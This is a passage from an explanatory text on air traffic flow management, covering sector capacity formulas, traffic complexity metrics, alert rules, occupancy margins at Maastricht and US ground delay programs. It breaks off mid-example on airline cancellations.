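Brazil calculates sector capacity without simulating any flights. Observers measure how long aircraft stay in the sector, how many radio exchanges each one needs and how long an exchange lasts. The formula is:

N = φ × T ÷ (η × τ)

N is the number of aircraft one controller can handle at once, T is the average crossing time, η is the number of radio exchanges per flight and τ is the average length of an exchange. The availability factor φ is usually between 40% of the controller's time in airspace without surveillance and 60% in airspace with it. In ICAO's example, flights take 12 minutes, or 720 seconds, to cross the sector, and each needs six calls of nine seconds:

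N = 60% × 720 ÷ (6 × 9) = 432 ÷ 54 = 8 aircraft

Each flight takes 54 seconds of radio time during its 720 seconds in the sector, or 7.5% of the controller's time, so eight flights fill the available 60% (φ). Without surveillance, φ would be 40% and the result would fall to five flights. ICAO describes φ as the share of time available for planning how to separate aircraft, but in the formula it is the share that radio calls may fill.

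With these figures, the calculation effectively allows 90 seconds per flight, compared with 36 in the old American rule, which would have allowed 18 aircraft in the same sector. Eight aircraft crossing in 12 minutes correspond to 40 entries an hour, a rate that does not depend on crossing time. The formula has no term for conflicts, so it assigns the same workload to every flight.

After calculating the number, Brazilian analysts adjust it for the main traffic flows, the complexity of the sector and the capacities of neighbouring sectors. The method takes little effort and is easy to check, but it relies more on this adjustment than CAPAN does. It also depends on good observations. For a version of the formula used in Saudi Arabia, ICAO relays expert advice to observe each quantity at least 25 times during peak traffic, with as many controllers as possible, because one unusually slow or fast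 speaker could distort the average.

### How a provider declares the number

Whatever the method, the provider's specialists compare the result with what controllers and supervisors know about the sector. According to ICAO, they typically also review safety information about high workload and observe the sector in real time. National rules determine who makes the final decision.

The provider then sends the value to the Network Manager, which stores it in its Central Airspace and Capacity Database. Pierre sets out the procedure for a permanent change:

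1. The local flow management position fills in a form and emails it to the Network Manager's airspace data supervisor, who normally confirms receipt within 48 hours.
2. If the change could affect traffic elsewhere, the supervisor passes it to a senior coordinator, who assesses its impact on the network.
3. The coordinator confirms that the change can go ahead, and the airspace data staff enter it in the database.

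This procedure covers capacities and monitoring values, whether measured by entries or occupancy. The Network Manager checks how a new value would affect the network but does not recalculate the controllers' workload. No step requires a regulator's approval, although national rules may require it separately. The provider remains responsible for the quality of the data, as a 2010 EU regulation on flow management also requires.

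Temporary changes are quicker. From six days before the flights until the day itself, local staff can enter a different value for a particular period directly in the Network Manager's systems, without altering the stored value. They must telephone first if the change is large or unusual. Europe's ATM Master Plan calls for providers' systems to send capacity values and sector openings to the Network Manager automatically.

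### A separate value for each sector configuration

A control centre needs capacity values for combined sectors as well as for individual ones. If two sectors can each take 40 flights an hour, a single team working both cannot take 80, but the combined limit is not necessarily 40 either. A flight that crosses both sectors enters the combined sector only once, and the team has no handoff between the halves, but it must watch more aircraft for conflicts. Analysts therefore have to calculate the combined sector's capacity separately. Zenner's curve for CJL, for instance, applies to a configuration labelled "17 Sectors South".

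A centre's capacity at any hour depends on which configuration is open. Local flow staff therefore send the Network Manager a schedule of configurations along with the capacity values. The Network Manager's software can compare traffic forecasts with different configurations and help staff choose one. Local manuals set the conditions for opening another sector. *ATM Sector Management*, a guide to splitting and combining sectors, gives two typical triggers, which are expected traffic above 90% of the sector's capacity or more than 20 aircraft expected on the radio frequency at once.

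Changing which flights count against a capacity value takes longer than changing the value itself. The Network Manager groups these flights into a "traffic volume", such as all flights through a sector or only those on certain routes. Staff can create a new traffic volume on the day if the airspace it refers to is already in the database. They can modify or delete an existing one only on the dates set by the international 28-day cycle for publishing aeronautical changes.

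### The yearly planning cycle

Providers review the capacity of individual sectors each season or year, while EUROCONTROL runs a yearly planning cycle for whole control centres, looking up to five years ahead. As Zenner presented it, the cycle aims to provide enough capacity for typical busy hours, but not every possible peak, under normal circumstances and without significant operational, economic or environmental penalties.

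The cycle follows the seasons, as Russo, in *Network Capacity Planning Process*, describes:

- In summer, analysts evaluate performance and estimate each centre's baseline, the capacity it can already provide.
- In autumn, they update the traffic forecast and calculate how much capacity each centre needs to keep delay at its target. Providers respond with plans.
- In winter, EUROCONTROL reports on the past year and combines the providers' plans into a network plan.
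- In spring, analysts issue a new traffic forecast and predict delays, and providers update their plans.

Capacity managers from all European providers meet in a planning group to agree on methods and discuss capacity plans. A provider can promise more controllers, new equipment, redesigned sectors or longer opening hours for existing sectors. The delay forecast includes these promises before anyone knows whether the provider will keep them.

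Providers can also change their plans when the delay forecast looks bad. After a special meeting on 18 February 2025 about the coming summer, providers in Bulgaria, Croatia, France, Germany, Spain, and Serbia and Montenegro submitted improved capacity plans, and EUROCONTROL updated its delay forecast. EUROCONTROL also planned to reroute some traffic, which it expected to reduce delay by an average of 0.42 minutes per flight, or 4.6 million minutes in total.

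Planning becomes more detailed during the season. EUROCONTROL holds a weekly teleconference on a rolling plan that covers traffic for the next eight weeks and capacity for the next six. Providers supply the configurations and capacities for about 90 control centres. Analysts then simulate the traffic with the sectors that providers plan to open, and again with the maximum number they could open.

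## Measuring traffic complexity instead of counting aircraft

Suppose two sectors each hold 12 aircraft. In the first, all flights cruise at steady altitudes in the same direction along parallel routes, more than 10 nautical miles apart. In the second, five flights are climbing or descending, three are turning, and two pairs are on course to come too close to each other. The second sector's controller has far more to do, but an alert set at 13 aircraft would not go off in either sector.

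Since the 1990s, researchers have looked for a measure that would distinguish these two situations, usually calling it "dynamic density". The term comes from a 1995 industry report on free flight, a plan to give crews more choice over their routes. According to *Dynamic Density and Complexity Metrics for Realtime Traffic Flow Management*, a MITRE paper by Masalonis, Callaham and Wanke, the measure was meant to identify times and places where traffic was too complex for that freedom. *Dynamic Density*, a 2002 conference paper by Kopardekar and Magyarits, defines it as the combined effect of everything that makes a sector difficult to control at a given time.

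### The equation and its features

In practice, dynamic density is a weighted sum. Laudeman, Shelden and colleagues (1998), in *Dynamic Density*, a NASA report with the same short title, used this form:

DD = W₁ × C₁ + W₂ × C₂ + … + W₈ × C₈ + TD

Each C is a feature of the traffic, each W is the weight given to that feature, and TD is traffic density, here the number of aircraft in the sector. The original equation also had a term for the controller's intent, because the same turn can take a lot of thought or very little, depending on why the controller ordered it. The team left this term out because radar tracks do not show the reason for a turn.

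Five current or former controllers suggested the features in interviews. The team then estimated the weights in two ways. It ran a regression against the observed activity of controllers in Denver, which also gave the aircraft count a weight. It also surveyed 65 controllers in Oakland, who rated on a scale of 1 to 5 how much work each feature adds. The last two columns below apply the features to the two imaginary sectors.

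| Number of aircraft that, in a two-minute period, | Regression weight | Survey weight | Parallel traffic | Crossing traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| are in the sector | 0.79 | 1.00 | 12 | 12 |
| turn by more than 15 degrees | 2.17 | 2.40 | 0 | 3 |
| change speed by more than 10 knots or Mach 0.02 | dropped | 2.45 | 0 | 3 |
| change altitude by more than 750 feet | 0.88 | 2.94 | 0 | 5 |
| are within 5 nautical miles of another | 1.02 | 2.45 | 0 | 0 |
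| are 5–10 miles from the nearest other | 1.18 | 1.83 | 0 | 2 |
| have a predicted conflict with one under 25 miles away | dropped | 4.00 | 0 | 0 |
| have a predicted conflict with one 25–40 miles away | 1.85 | 3.00 | 0 | 2 |
| have a predicted conflict with one 40–70 miles away | 1.85 | 2.11 | 0 | 2 |
| Dynamic density, with regression weights | | | 9.5 | 30.2 |

The score has no natural unit, so a score of 30 does not mean three times as much work as a score of 10. The weights also reflect where the team collected its data. The Denver sectors handled many arrivals, which controllers had to turn towards their entry points, and turns got the largest weight.

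Controllers in the survey considered a predicted conflict at short range the most demanding feature, but the regression gave it almost no weight. Laudeman and colleagues suggest that such conflicts were too rare to matter, since controllers usually separate aircraft earlier. On the half of the data not used to fit the regression weights, the survey weights gave a correlation of 0.65 with controller activity, compared with 0.67 when every feature had a weight of one and 0.71 with the regression weights.

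### Tests against a simple count

Laudeman and colleagues measured workload by controllers' activity. Observers sat behind the radar controllers of four high-altitude Denver sectors for a total of 24.5 hours and logged the controllers' radio exchanges and display adjustments.

The joint FAA and NASA study that Kopardekar and Magyarits describe relied on judgment instead. At four control centers (Atlanta, Cleveland, Denver and Fort Worth), 72 controllers and supervisors watched replays of traffic and rated its complexity every two minutes on a scale of 1 to 7. The replays, 72 half-hour samples from 36 sectors, produced more than 6,400 ratings. The researchers compared four metrics, including a version of Laudeman's, and then combined all their variables in a single equation, which fitted the ratings best.

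The pooled metric performed worst in Cleveland, so Kopardekar, Schwartz and colleagues (2009) studied that center's airspace again in *Airspace Complexity Measurement*. This time the raters controlled the traffic themselves in a simulator. Six controllers and a supervisor worked three sectors and gave 693 ratings. The regression kept 17 of 52 candidate variables.

Manning and Pfleiderer (2006), in *Relationship of Sector Activity and Sector Complexity to Air Traffic Controller Taskload*, expected a count to do as well as a complexity measure. They used 164 six-minute samples of the Atlanta and Fort Worth traffic from the joint study to try to predict how many computer entries the controllers had made. Their complexity measure gave equal weight to seven factors, including severe weather, radio time and the percentage of aircraft climbing or descending.

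The table gives the share of the variation in workload that each model accounted for. For the joint study, the figures are the squares of the published correlations, 0.48 and 0.62.

| Study | Measure of workload | Count alone | Count and complexity features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laudeman and colleagues | Observed actions | 33% | 55% |
| Kopardekar and Magyarits | Ratings of replays | 23% | 39% |
| Kopardekar and colleagues | Ratings while controlling | 46% | 69% |
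| Manning and Pfleiderer | Computer entries | 29% | 29% |

Part of the gain in Denver may be circular. Controllers usually turn an aircraft by radio, so one turn raises both the complexity score and the activity count that the score is supposed to predict. The joint study avoids this problem. On the 12 samples it held back for testing, the pooled metric came within one point of the rating 77% of the time. Kopardekar and Magyarits report 63%, but their total includes 205 intervals with missing data.

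Manning and Pfleiderer's measure added nothing to the aircraft count. They point out that most of the traffic was easy, with an average rating of 3.4, so there was little variation to explain. The choice of factors probably mattered too, since most of Laudeman's are numbers of aircraft, which tend to rise with traffic, while several of Manning and Pfleiderer's are percentages or yes-or-no conditions.

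Manning and Pfleiderer also questioned the ratings. Nobody had defined complexity for the raters, and their ratings correlated much more strongly with the aircraft count (0.66) than with the complexity measure (0.17). Manning and Pfleiderer suspect that the raters were judging workload instead. That would be a problem for a theory of complexity, but less of one for setting a traffic limit, since the limit is meant to control workload.

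The evidence is weakest for climbing and descending aircraft, which most descriptions of difficult traffic mention. In Denver, the weight for altitude changes fell just short of statistical significance. When Masalonis and colleagues reanalysed the joint study's ratings with a set of 12 metrics, leaving out altitude changes made almost no difference at any of the four centers. In the Cleveland simulation, each aircraft added 0.32 to the predicted rating, but each climbing aircraft also subtracted 0.52, so adding a climbing flight could lower the predicted rating. Regression can produce such results when features overlap, and a traffic manager would have good reason to distrust them. Masalonis and colleagues required that adding an aircraft never lower the complexity given by a usable metric.

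### EUROCONTROL's complexity score

EUROCONTROL uses a different measure, which involves no ratings and no fitted weights. EUROCONTROL's *Traffic Complexity Score Dataset* describes how analysts divide the airspace into cells 20 nautical miles square and 3,000 feet high. Two aircraft in the same cell at the same time count as an interaction. The score has two parts:

- Adjusted density is the number of minutes of interaction per flight-hour.
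- The structural index adds up three shares of the interaction time: the time when the two aircraft have different headings, when they differ in whether they are climbing, cruising or descending, and when they have different speeds.

The complexity score is the product of the two. EUROCONTROL's sample record for Slovenia has 89.4 flight-hours and 9.4 hours of interactions, including 5.8 hours of horizontal, 1.0 of vertical and 1.5 of speed interactions:

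Adjusted density = 9.4 ÷ 89.4 × 60 = 6.31 minutes per flight-hour

Structural index = (5.8 + 1.0 + 1.5) ÷ 9.4 = 0.883

Complexity score = 6.31 × 0.883 = 5.57 minutes per flight-hour

Parallel cruising flights at the same speed can raise the density, but they add nothing to the score.

EUROCONTROL uses the score to compare providers, not to restrict flights. Some providers handle far more flight-hours per controller-hour than others, and EUROCONTROL's *ATM Cost-Effectiveness (ACE) Benchmarking Handbook* (2023) lists traffic complexity among the operating conditions that contribute to the difference. A provider with complex traffic can therefore argue that the complexity explains part of its lower productivity. The score covers a provider's whole airspace for a day, so it cannot show whether one sector will be overloaded at a particular hour.

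The speed component depends on a database of aircraft performance, and EUROCONTROL used one version for 2014 to 2016 and another for 2017 to 2019. A change in a provider's score between 2016 and 2017 may therefore come from the switch in versions rather than from the traffic.

### Why flow managers still restrict by count

Traffic managers can use an aircraft count to work out how many flights to remove. Masalonis and colleagues give the example of a sector three aircraft over its limit, where the solution is to remove three flights. An occupancy limit also converts easily into an hourly entry rate.

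A complexity score has no such conversion, because its value depends on which flights are removed. In the crossing traffic above, removing a steady cruising flight lowers the score by 0.79. Removing one aircraft from a conflicting pair lowers it by at least 4.49, since the other aircraft no longer has a conflict either. In principle, this favors the score, because the manager could protect the sector by delaying fewer flights. But the manager would have to know an hour or two ahead which aircraft will conflict, and then explain to an airline why its flight was chosen, whereas anyone can check a count.

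Complexity is hard to forecast, though so are aircraft counts. Sridhar, Sheth and Grabbe (1998), in *Airspace Complexity and its Application in Air Traffic Management*, took Laudeman's metric as given and tested how well software could predict it for ten sectors around Dallas and Fort Worth. In a sector near the edge of the center's airspace, forecasts five minutes ahead were accurate, but forecasts 20 minutes ahead missed the pattern because the software did not yet have data on many of the aircraft. Adding flights from up to 250 nautical miles outside the center cut the average error across the ten sectors from 9.9 to 7.2 points of dynamic density. One departure sector still had an average error of 23.9 because the software left out flights until they appeared on radar.

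Kopardekar and Magyarits compared models' forecasts up to two hours ahead. Their original equation performed worst, but a version that included the forecasting time fitted the ratings better than a predicted aircraft count did, with a correlation of 0.63 against 0.41. On this evidence, poor forecasts justify refitting the equation rather than going back to counting aircraft.

The weights also differ from center to center. Aircraft density contributed more to the ratings in Cleveland than in some other centers. Masalonis and colleagues found that fitting separate weights for each center improved the predictions only slightly, and thought a common set would be adequate to start with. A more practical obstacle is that models of dynamic density need many inputs that control centers do not usually have, as Romani de Oliveira, Ayhan and colleagues point out in the Boeing paper *A Predictive Services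 Architecture for Efficient Airspace Operations* (2025).

Masalonis and colleagues interviewed eight traffic managers in Kansas City and Indianapolis and asked them to rate 16 factors from 1 to 5. The predicted peak count tied for the highest average rating, at 4.63, and merging or crossing traffic at the same altitude was close behind at 4.50. The managers disagreed about a display with four separate measures of workload. Some preferred a single number and worried about having too much to look at. Others thought the display would help them decide whether a sector with a red alert was "really red", and that they might not need to restrict traffic if only one measure was high.

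The European ATM Master Plan's *FCM06 — Traffic Complexity Assessment* (2022) similarly called for an end to the "rigid application" of restrictions based on standard capacity thresholds. It gave providers until 1 January 2022 to install local tools that would evaluate the complexity of expected traffic, so that staff could adjust capacity or change particular flights early. The plan now lists the objective as "Removed".

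Simulations suggest that such tools could reduce delay. Lai and Zelinski (2009) compared three kinds of sector limit: those based on a simplified dynamic density, those then in use, and those set at five-thirds of the average crossing time in minutes, which is equivalent to the 36-second rule. The complexity-based limits produced less delay and let more flights through. However, a traffic simulation cannot show whether controllers could have handled the extra flights safely.

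### Learning complexity from data

Machine learning can replace the fixed weighted sum with a more flexible model, but it still needs examples of easy and difficult traffic. Gianazza and Guittet (2006), in *Selection and Evaluation of Air Traffic Complexity Metrics*, took their examples from daily operations instead of asking controllers for ratings. They condensed 27 published indicators into a smaller set of components and trained neural networks to relate these to the sector configurations that were open at the time. They assumed that supervisors split sectors when workload is high and combine them when it is low. Operational records provide plenty of realistic data, but a supervisor may leave a busy sector whole because no second team is free, and a model trained on such decisions would reflect staffing as well as complexity.

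de Rooij, Stienstra and colleagues (2023), in *Contributing Factors to Flight-Centric Complexity in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, a study by Delft University of Technology and the Maastricht control centre, applied the idea to individual flights. They trained a model on ratings by 15 controllers to identify which flights add complexity. The purpose was to decide which flights a future automated system could take over, leaving the rest to the controller.

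The 2025 Boeing work went back to predicting counts. Romani de Oliveira and colleagues trained a separate model for each of 1,534 US sectors to estimate the number of aircraft in each 15-minute period. They used 172 days of traffic from 2018, and the inputs were the date, time and weather, without flight plans. The models were most accurate in nearly empty sectors, where they could predict zero, and in sectors with more than 450 flights a day. They were least accurate in sectors with roughly 100 to 200 flights a day. The test was easier than real forecasting because the team picked the test periods at random from the same 172 days, so a model could have trained on the periods just before and after the one it had to predict.

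## Forecasting sector load and leaving a margin for error

Flow managers base their working forecasts on individual flight plans rather than on statistics about past traffic. Software estimates when each flight will enter and leave every sector on its route, then counts the flights in each sector by the minute or the hour. Errors in the estimated entry times are a major cause of wrong counts.

### From flight plan to forecast

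Flight plans reach the Network Manager's flow software up to five days before departure. For each one, the software uses a profile of where the flight will be, at what altitude and when. As Pierre describes, the forecast of sector load always draws on the best information available for each flight:

1. Before the airline files a plan, the software can use a predicted flight. It drops the prediction four hours before departure if no plan has arrived.
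2. Once there is a plan, the entry times come from the plan and from any later messages about delays or changes.
3. If a flow restriction affects the flight, the software uses the assigned take-off time.
4. After take-off, the software uses the actual departure time and radar positions.

Radar positions arrive every 30 or 60 seconds. The software recalculates the rest of the flight if the aircraft is more than a minute off its predicted time, more than 10 nautical miles off its route, or more than 400 feet from its expected altitude when cruising (1,000 feet when climbing or descending). It also uses the aircraft's measured speed to update the times further along the route.

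If a flight should be airborne but does not appear on radar, the software moves its expected times five minutes later, up to three times. After 17 minutes it suspends the flight and waits for a new departure time. Until then, the forecast for sectors downstream may include an aircraft that is still at the gate.

Late departures are the largest source of error. Gilbo and Smith (2011), in *New Ways of Looking at Sector Demand and Sector Alerts*, measured errors in the American system's predictions of sector entry times 45 minutes ahead. The standard deviation was about 4 minutes for airborne flights and 15 minutes for flights that had not yet departed. Flights on the ground tended to arrive later than predicted, and airborne flights earlier. Airborne flights may arrive early because controllers often let crews skip part of the planned route. A heavy aircraft that climbs slowly may reach a high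 sector late or pass beneath it. Unexpected winds change arrival times, and storms can send flights through sectors that were not in their plans.

An error of 15 minutes is longer than many flights spend in a sector. Suppose a flight should be halfway through a 12-minute crossing at 10:00, and errors follow a symmetric version of the double-exponential curve Gilbo and Smith fitted. An airborne flight would have an 88% chance of being in the sector at 10:00, compared with only 43% for a flight still on the ground.

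### One busy minute and a 15-minute alert

Gilbo and Oiesen (2008), in *A new method for determining a sector alert*, make three criticisms of the American rule that one minute above the MAP value triggers an alert for a whole 15-minute block. One minute is a poor guide to the workload in the other fourteen. Small changes in the forecast, which the system updates every minute, can make an alert switch on and off repeatedly. The result also depends on arbitrary boundaries, since two busy minutes that fall on either side of a quarter-hour boundary produce 30 minutes of alerts.

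Gilbo and colleagues proposed basing alerts on a pattern of busy minutes instead. Under their "3 on, 3 off" rule, an alert requires at least three minutes above the MAP value and ends after three consecutive minutes at or below it. In one example, the existing rule raised alerts for a full half-hour, while the new rule produced an 11-minute alert and a 3-minute alert and ignored two busy minutes between them.

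Gilbo and Smith also tested a weighted average. This method replaces each minute's forecast with an average over the surrounding minutes, with weights that reflect how early or late flights are likely to be. It smooths the forecast more for flights on the ground than for airborne ones. They applied all the rules to about 810,000 minutes of sector forecasts from April 2009 and April 2010:

| Alert rule | Number of alerts | Total minutes under alert | Average length (minutes) |
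|---|---|---|---|
| Existing rule | 783 | 17,610 | 22 |
| 3 on, 3 off | 518 | 4,007 | 8 |
| 3 on, 8 off | 513 | 4,496 | 9 |
| 5 on, 5 off | 302 | 3,316 | 11 |
| 8 on, 3 off | 135 | 2,075 | 15 |
| 8 on, 8 off | 143 | 2,508 | 18 |
| Weighted average | 64 | 1,060 | 17 |

Only 4,365 of the forecast minutes were above the MAP value, so at least three-quarters of the alert time under the existing rule was at or below that value. The number of alerts depended heavily on how many busy minutes were needed to start one, but only slightly on how many quiet minutes were needed to end one.

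The benefit varied by sector. In one Boston sector, the pattern rules cut the time under alert by 84 to 95%, but in one New York sector they cut it by only 22 to 46%. In another New York sector, "3 on, 3 off" raised the number of alerts from 16 to 20 because it split long alerts into shorter ones, but the total time under alert fell from 480 minutes to 119.

Fewer alerts are not necessarily better, and the comparison used only forecasts, without checking which alerts preceded a real overload. The weighted average raised no alert for the Boston sector, which had 73 forecast minutes above its MAP value. Comparing an average with the MAP value roughly means waiting until an overload is more likely than not, but a manager might want to know about a 30% chance. Gilbo and Smith therefore also proposed showing the probability of exceeding the MAP value, so that managers could choose the level at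 which to act. To avoid hiding short peaks, Gilbo and colleagues suggested displaying them in a different colour from longer ones.

In 2018 the FAA changed how it calculates MAP values, describing this as the "initial phase" of improving the alert function. The change dealt with where to set the limit and did not address how many minutes above it should trigger an alert.

### Sustained and peak values in Europe

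European centres can set two occupancy limits for a sector, a peak limit for short periods and a sustained limit for longer ones. If forecast occupancy exceeds the peak limit, the Network Manager's display turns red. If it exceeds the sustained limit more than a set number of times within a given period, the display turns orange. Like the American pattern rules, the second rule requires more than a single busy minute to trigger an alert.

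These values supplement the hourly entry limit. *Hourly Entry Count Versus Occupancy Count Relationship* (Dalichampt and Plusquellec, 2007) gives an illustrative example in which a sector held from 3 to 12 aircraft when the entry count was 32 flights an hour.

*The Luxembourg high*, a 2013 article by the Maastricht controller Senger, explains how staff there use the limits. Traffic may exceed the sustained value for up to five minutes but should not exceed the peak value. (Senger describes the sustained value as a count of entries over 20 minutes, whereas the Network Manager's current manual defines it by occupancy.) When an overload looks likely, the flow management officer and the capacity supervisor check the flight list to see how many flights will climb or descend, whether the traffic will bunch in one part of the sector, and whether there are military or test flights. If they decide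 to act, they usually keep a few short-haul flights at lower altitudes, which can avoid hours of delay from a broader restriction.

The article also describes how the values changed for a new sector, Luxembourg High, which opened on 4 April 2013. For the first few days, the centre limited it to 45 flights an hour and a peak of 9 aircraft so that controllers could get used to it. Controllers soon reported that they could take more, and traffic was bunching up when the restrictions ended. On 11 April, the centre raised the values to 55 flights an hour and a peak of 14 aircraft. It later took the configuration out of use because controllers of the neighbouring high sectors were concerned about flights descending towards Paris.

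According to Pierre, the Network Manager bases its own decisions on entry counts and leaves occupancy to local staff. In 2025 it began a trial that lets nine providers request restrictions based on occupancy, with or without an entry limit (EUROCONTROL, *Occupancy procedure Operational Trial 2025*, 2025). The aim is to control short peaks that keep moving as the forecast changes, with less work than selecting flights by hand.

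### Why Maastricht's sectors are half full on average

Even a well-run centre does not keep its sectors close to their limits. Wangnick's 2020 study from the Maastricht centre, *ACC Capacity, Cost and Overload Avoidance Trade-Offs*, used records of every open sector and every flight since 2011. An average Maastricht sector held about nine aircraft, at least twice as many as at comparable centres, but the monitoring values were nearly twice that average.

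To find out why, Wangnick calculated the number of aircraft in each sector minute by minute. For most sectors, the counts closely followed a Poisson distribution, which describes how many events occur when they happen independently at a steady average rate. Flow managers had controlled the hourly rate, but within each hour flights still entered the sectors almost at random. Wangnick attributes this to variations in take-off times and climbs and to the actions of upstream controllers. The sectors used at night did not fit this distribution because they had too little traffic to fill them.

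For one sector, Wangnick measured how often traffic exceeded the monitoring values:

| How occupancy is measured | Time above sustained value | Time above peak value |
|---|---|---|
| All flights present during any part of a minute | 1.3% | 0.3% |
| Average over one minute | 0.30% | 0.04% |
| Average over five minutes | 0.17% | 0.02% |

The first row matches the way Maastricht defines its monitoring values. On that measure, the sector would spend 13 of every 1,000 hours above the sustained value and 3 above the peak value. Wangnick concludes that a centre must keep average occupancy to about half of what a team can safely manage.

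The data support leaving a substantial margin more strongly than they support setting it at exactly half. Some of the unused capacity comes from hours of low demand. The records also show traffic after supervisors had split sectors and restricted flights, so they do not show how often it would have exceeded the limits without those steps. Wangnick did not compare the peaks with controllers' reports of overload, a comparison that would help a centre decide how much time above the values is acceptable.

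### An example with a limit of 18 aircraft

A simple calculation shows why the margin has to be large. Suppose that a sector has a limit of 18 aircraft and that flights enter independently at a steady average rate. The number inside then follows a Poisson distribution with mean m, and the probability of finding exactly k aircraft is:

P(k) = m^k × e^(−m) ÷ k!

Adding up the probabilities for 19 or more aircraft gives the share of time above the limit. The entry rates below are based on an assumed crossing time of 12 minutes per flight, and the last column is based on an assumed 16 hours of sector operation.

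| Average aircraft in sector | Entries per hour | Time above 18 | Minutes above 18 per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 45 | 0.2% | 2 |
| 12 | 60 | 4% | 36 |
| 14 | 70 | 12% | 113 |
| 18 | 90 | 44% | 420 |

Raising the average from 9 to 12 increases traffic by a third but makes the time above the limit about 15 times as long. Average load therefore has to be well below the limit, even if the provider has set the limit correctly.

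The right fraction depends on the size of the limit. The standard deviation of a Poisson distribution is the square root of its mean, so if a sector averages 9 aircraft, the standard deviation is 3 and a limit of 18 is three standard deviations above the mean. With the same margin, a sector with a limit of 12 could average only about 5 aircraft, or 43% of its limit. One with a limit of 36 could average about 22, or 61%. Random variation is smaller relative to the mean when the mean is larger, which is another reason splitting a sector in two does not double its capacity.

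### The rising cost of opening more sectors

Wangnick also measured how quickly the benefit of opening more sectors shrinks. Maastricht needed an average of 3.3 controllers on duty for each open sector, plus about two supervisors for the whole centre. The number of controllers rose linearly with the number of sectors, but the number of flights handled did not, because average occupancy per sector was highest when a group of sectors was split in two and fell with each further split. As a result, the number of controllers needed rose ever more steeply as capacity increased, in a curve Wangnick describes as seemingly exponential.

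In 2017, the centre temporarily split its Brussels group into seven sectors, and the group then held fewer aircraft on average than it had with six. Wangnick takes this as a sign that extra teams no longer help in the densest airspace, and that further growth there would require each team to handle more traffic, perhaps with more automation. However, the average may also have fallen because demand was low while the seven sectors were open.

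Small increases in the traffic one team can handle may save a lot of staff time. Between 2017 and 2019, average occupancy at Maastricht rose from 8.3 to 9.3 aircraft per sector. Within each size of configuration, it rose by less than one aircraft, except in the common four-sector configurations, where it fell slightly. Most of the overall increase came from using two or three sectors in periods when the centre would previously have opened four or more.

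### What better prediction would recover

Better forecasts would reduce the part of the margin that covers forecast error. Maastricht's monitoring values include a buffer because staff decide whether to open or close sectors up to about an hour before the traffic arrives, when take-off times are still uncertain. With more reliable take-off times, the centre could raise the values or wait longer before restricting traffic. Staff could also combine sectors during a lull with less risk of having too few sectors open when traffic peaks.

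Even a perfect forecast of 20 aircraft in a sector would not reduce that number unless somebody acted on it. Supervisors could use the forecast to move two particular flights instead of limiting all traffic for an hour. To raise the average load safely, they would need flights to enter the sector more evenly.

In the example, halving the standard deviation at every traffic level would allow an average of 12.7 aircraft instead of 9, still three standard deviations below the limit. The sector could then accept 63 flights an hour instead of 45. This would require more punctual departures or closer control over when airborne flights reach the sector.

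## Holding flights on the ground in the United States

In a ground delay program, the FAA's national command center assigns each flight bound for a crowded airport a landing slot, a place in that day's arrival queue, and uses it to calculate a controlled take-off time. These slots last only as long as the program, whereas limits on airline schedules, such as the one at Chicago O'Hare, apply months ahead. The FAA's *ENR 1.9 Air Traffic Flow Management and Airspace Management* explains that airspace flow programs use the same method.

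Most ground delay programs start because an airport can land fewer aircraft than usual for several hours. The most common cause is bad weather, such as low cloud and poor visibility, according to the FAA's public explainer *Ground Delay Program*.

### The airport arrival rate

The airport arrival rate is the number of arriving aircraft that an airport and the airspace around it can accept in any 60 consecutive minutes under specific conditions. The FAA's *Chapter 10. Terminal Operations, Services, and Equipment* sets out how managers calculate it. They start with each runway's maximum rate, which is ground speed at the threshold divided by spacing:

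| Ground speed | 2.5 miles apart | 3 miles | 4 miles | 5 miles | 6 miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 130 knots | 52 an hour | 43 | 32 | 26 | 21 |
| 140 knots | 56 an hour | 46 | 35 | 28 | 23 |

The formula uses ground speed, so wind affects how many aircraft can land. If a stronger headwind slows aircraft from 140 to 130 knots over the ground, a runway with 2.5-mile spacing can handle four fewer landings an hour.

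Managers then reduce the figure for anything that slows the runway down, such as a crossing runway, departures that share it, noise rules, or a lack of exits that aircraft can take at speed. Finally, they add up the runways in use. They repeat the calculation for each runway configuration in four kinds of weather:

- In visual conditions, controllers can direct aircraft to a point from which the crews fly the approach by sight.
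- In marginal visual conditions, they cannot do this, but visual separation is still possible on the final approach.
- In instrument conditions, neither is possible.
- In low instrument conditions, crews need special low-visibility landing procedures, or controllers cannot bring aircraft as close together as 2.5 miles.

An airport has a set of standard rates, which managers review every February. On the day, they can adjust the rate for the mix of aircraft, the state of the runways, equipment failures or problems at the approach control facility. The director of the national command center must approve such a change.

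### How the FAA builds a program

Managers at the command center use software called Flight Schedule Monitor, which compares the number of flights due at an airport each hour with its arrival rate. The National Business Aviation Association's *Ground Delay Program* gives an example from Newark, where 47 flights were due in the hour from 18:00 UTC and the arrival rate was 32. The command center started a ground delay program at 17:00 with a rate of 34, rising to 38 from 20:00, which spread the excess flights over the following hours.

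Before starting a program, the command center discusses it with the airlines and control facilities affected. AVweb's *The Invisible Hand*, an account for pilots, describes conference calls in which they agree on the reduced rate. The command center then settles several things:

- The rate can change from hour to hour, as it did at Newark.
- The start and end times determine which scheduled arrivals the program covers.
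- The scope determines which departure airports it covers, by distance or by control center.
- Exemptions can remove particular facilities. Programs can cover the contiguous United States and some Canadian airports, so flights from other countries do not receive take-off times.
- A limit on the delay for any one flight is optional.

The software assigns landing slots to the included flights in order of scheduled arrival, then subtracts each flight's expected flying time from its slot to get its take-off time. A flight with a landing slot at 12:12 and 90 minutes of flying time would have a take-off time of 10:42. It complies if it takes off within five minutes of that time.

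If a flight cannot make its controlled take-off time, the control tower must get a new one. Under the FAA's 2014 order, towers with the right software could request a later time directly, but had to call the command center if the software offered nothing acceptable, which normally meant at least two more hours of delay. Other measures should not further delay flights that have a controlled time, except for spacing restrictions that the command center has approved. Air ambulances and flights recovering from a diversion can get priority.

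The command center revises the program when the rate changes. Towers at the affected airport report how many aircraft landed and took off each hour so that the command center can adjust quickly. Before canceling a program, it works out with the facilities and airlines how to release the waiting flights, which could overload the airport again if they all left at once.

### Why airlines withheld news of cancellations

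The FAA originally built these programs by hand, then with software called Groverjack. Both methods used published airline schedules and did not account for changes airlines made on the day. The airlines knew which of their flights would not operate, but had little reason to tell the FAA.

Suppose low cloud cuts an airport's arrival rate to 30 an hour, so that landing slots are two minutes apart. Eight flights are due one a minute from 12:00. The first lands on time, the second is a minute late, and so on up to the eighth, which is seven minutes late. The delays total 28 minutes. Airline A has the third and seventh flights, with slots at 12:04 and 12:12, and decides to cancel the third.

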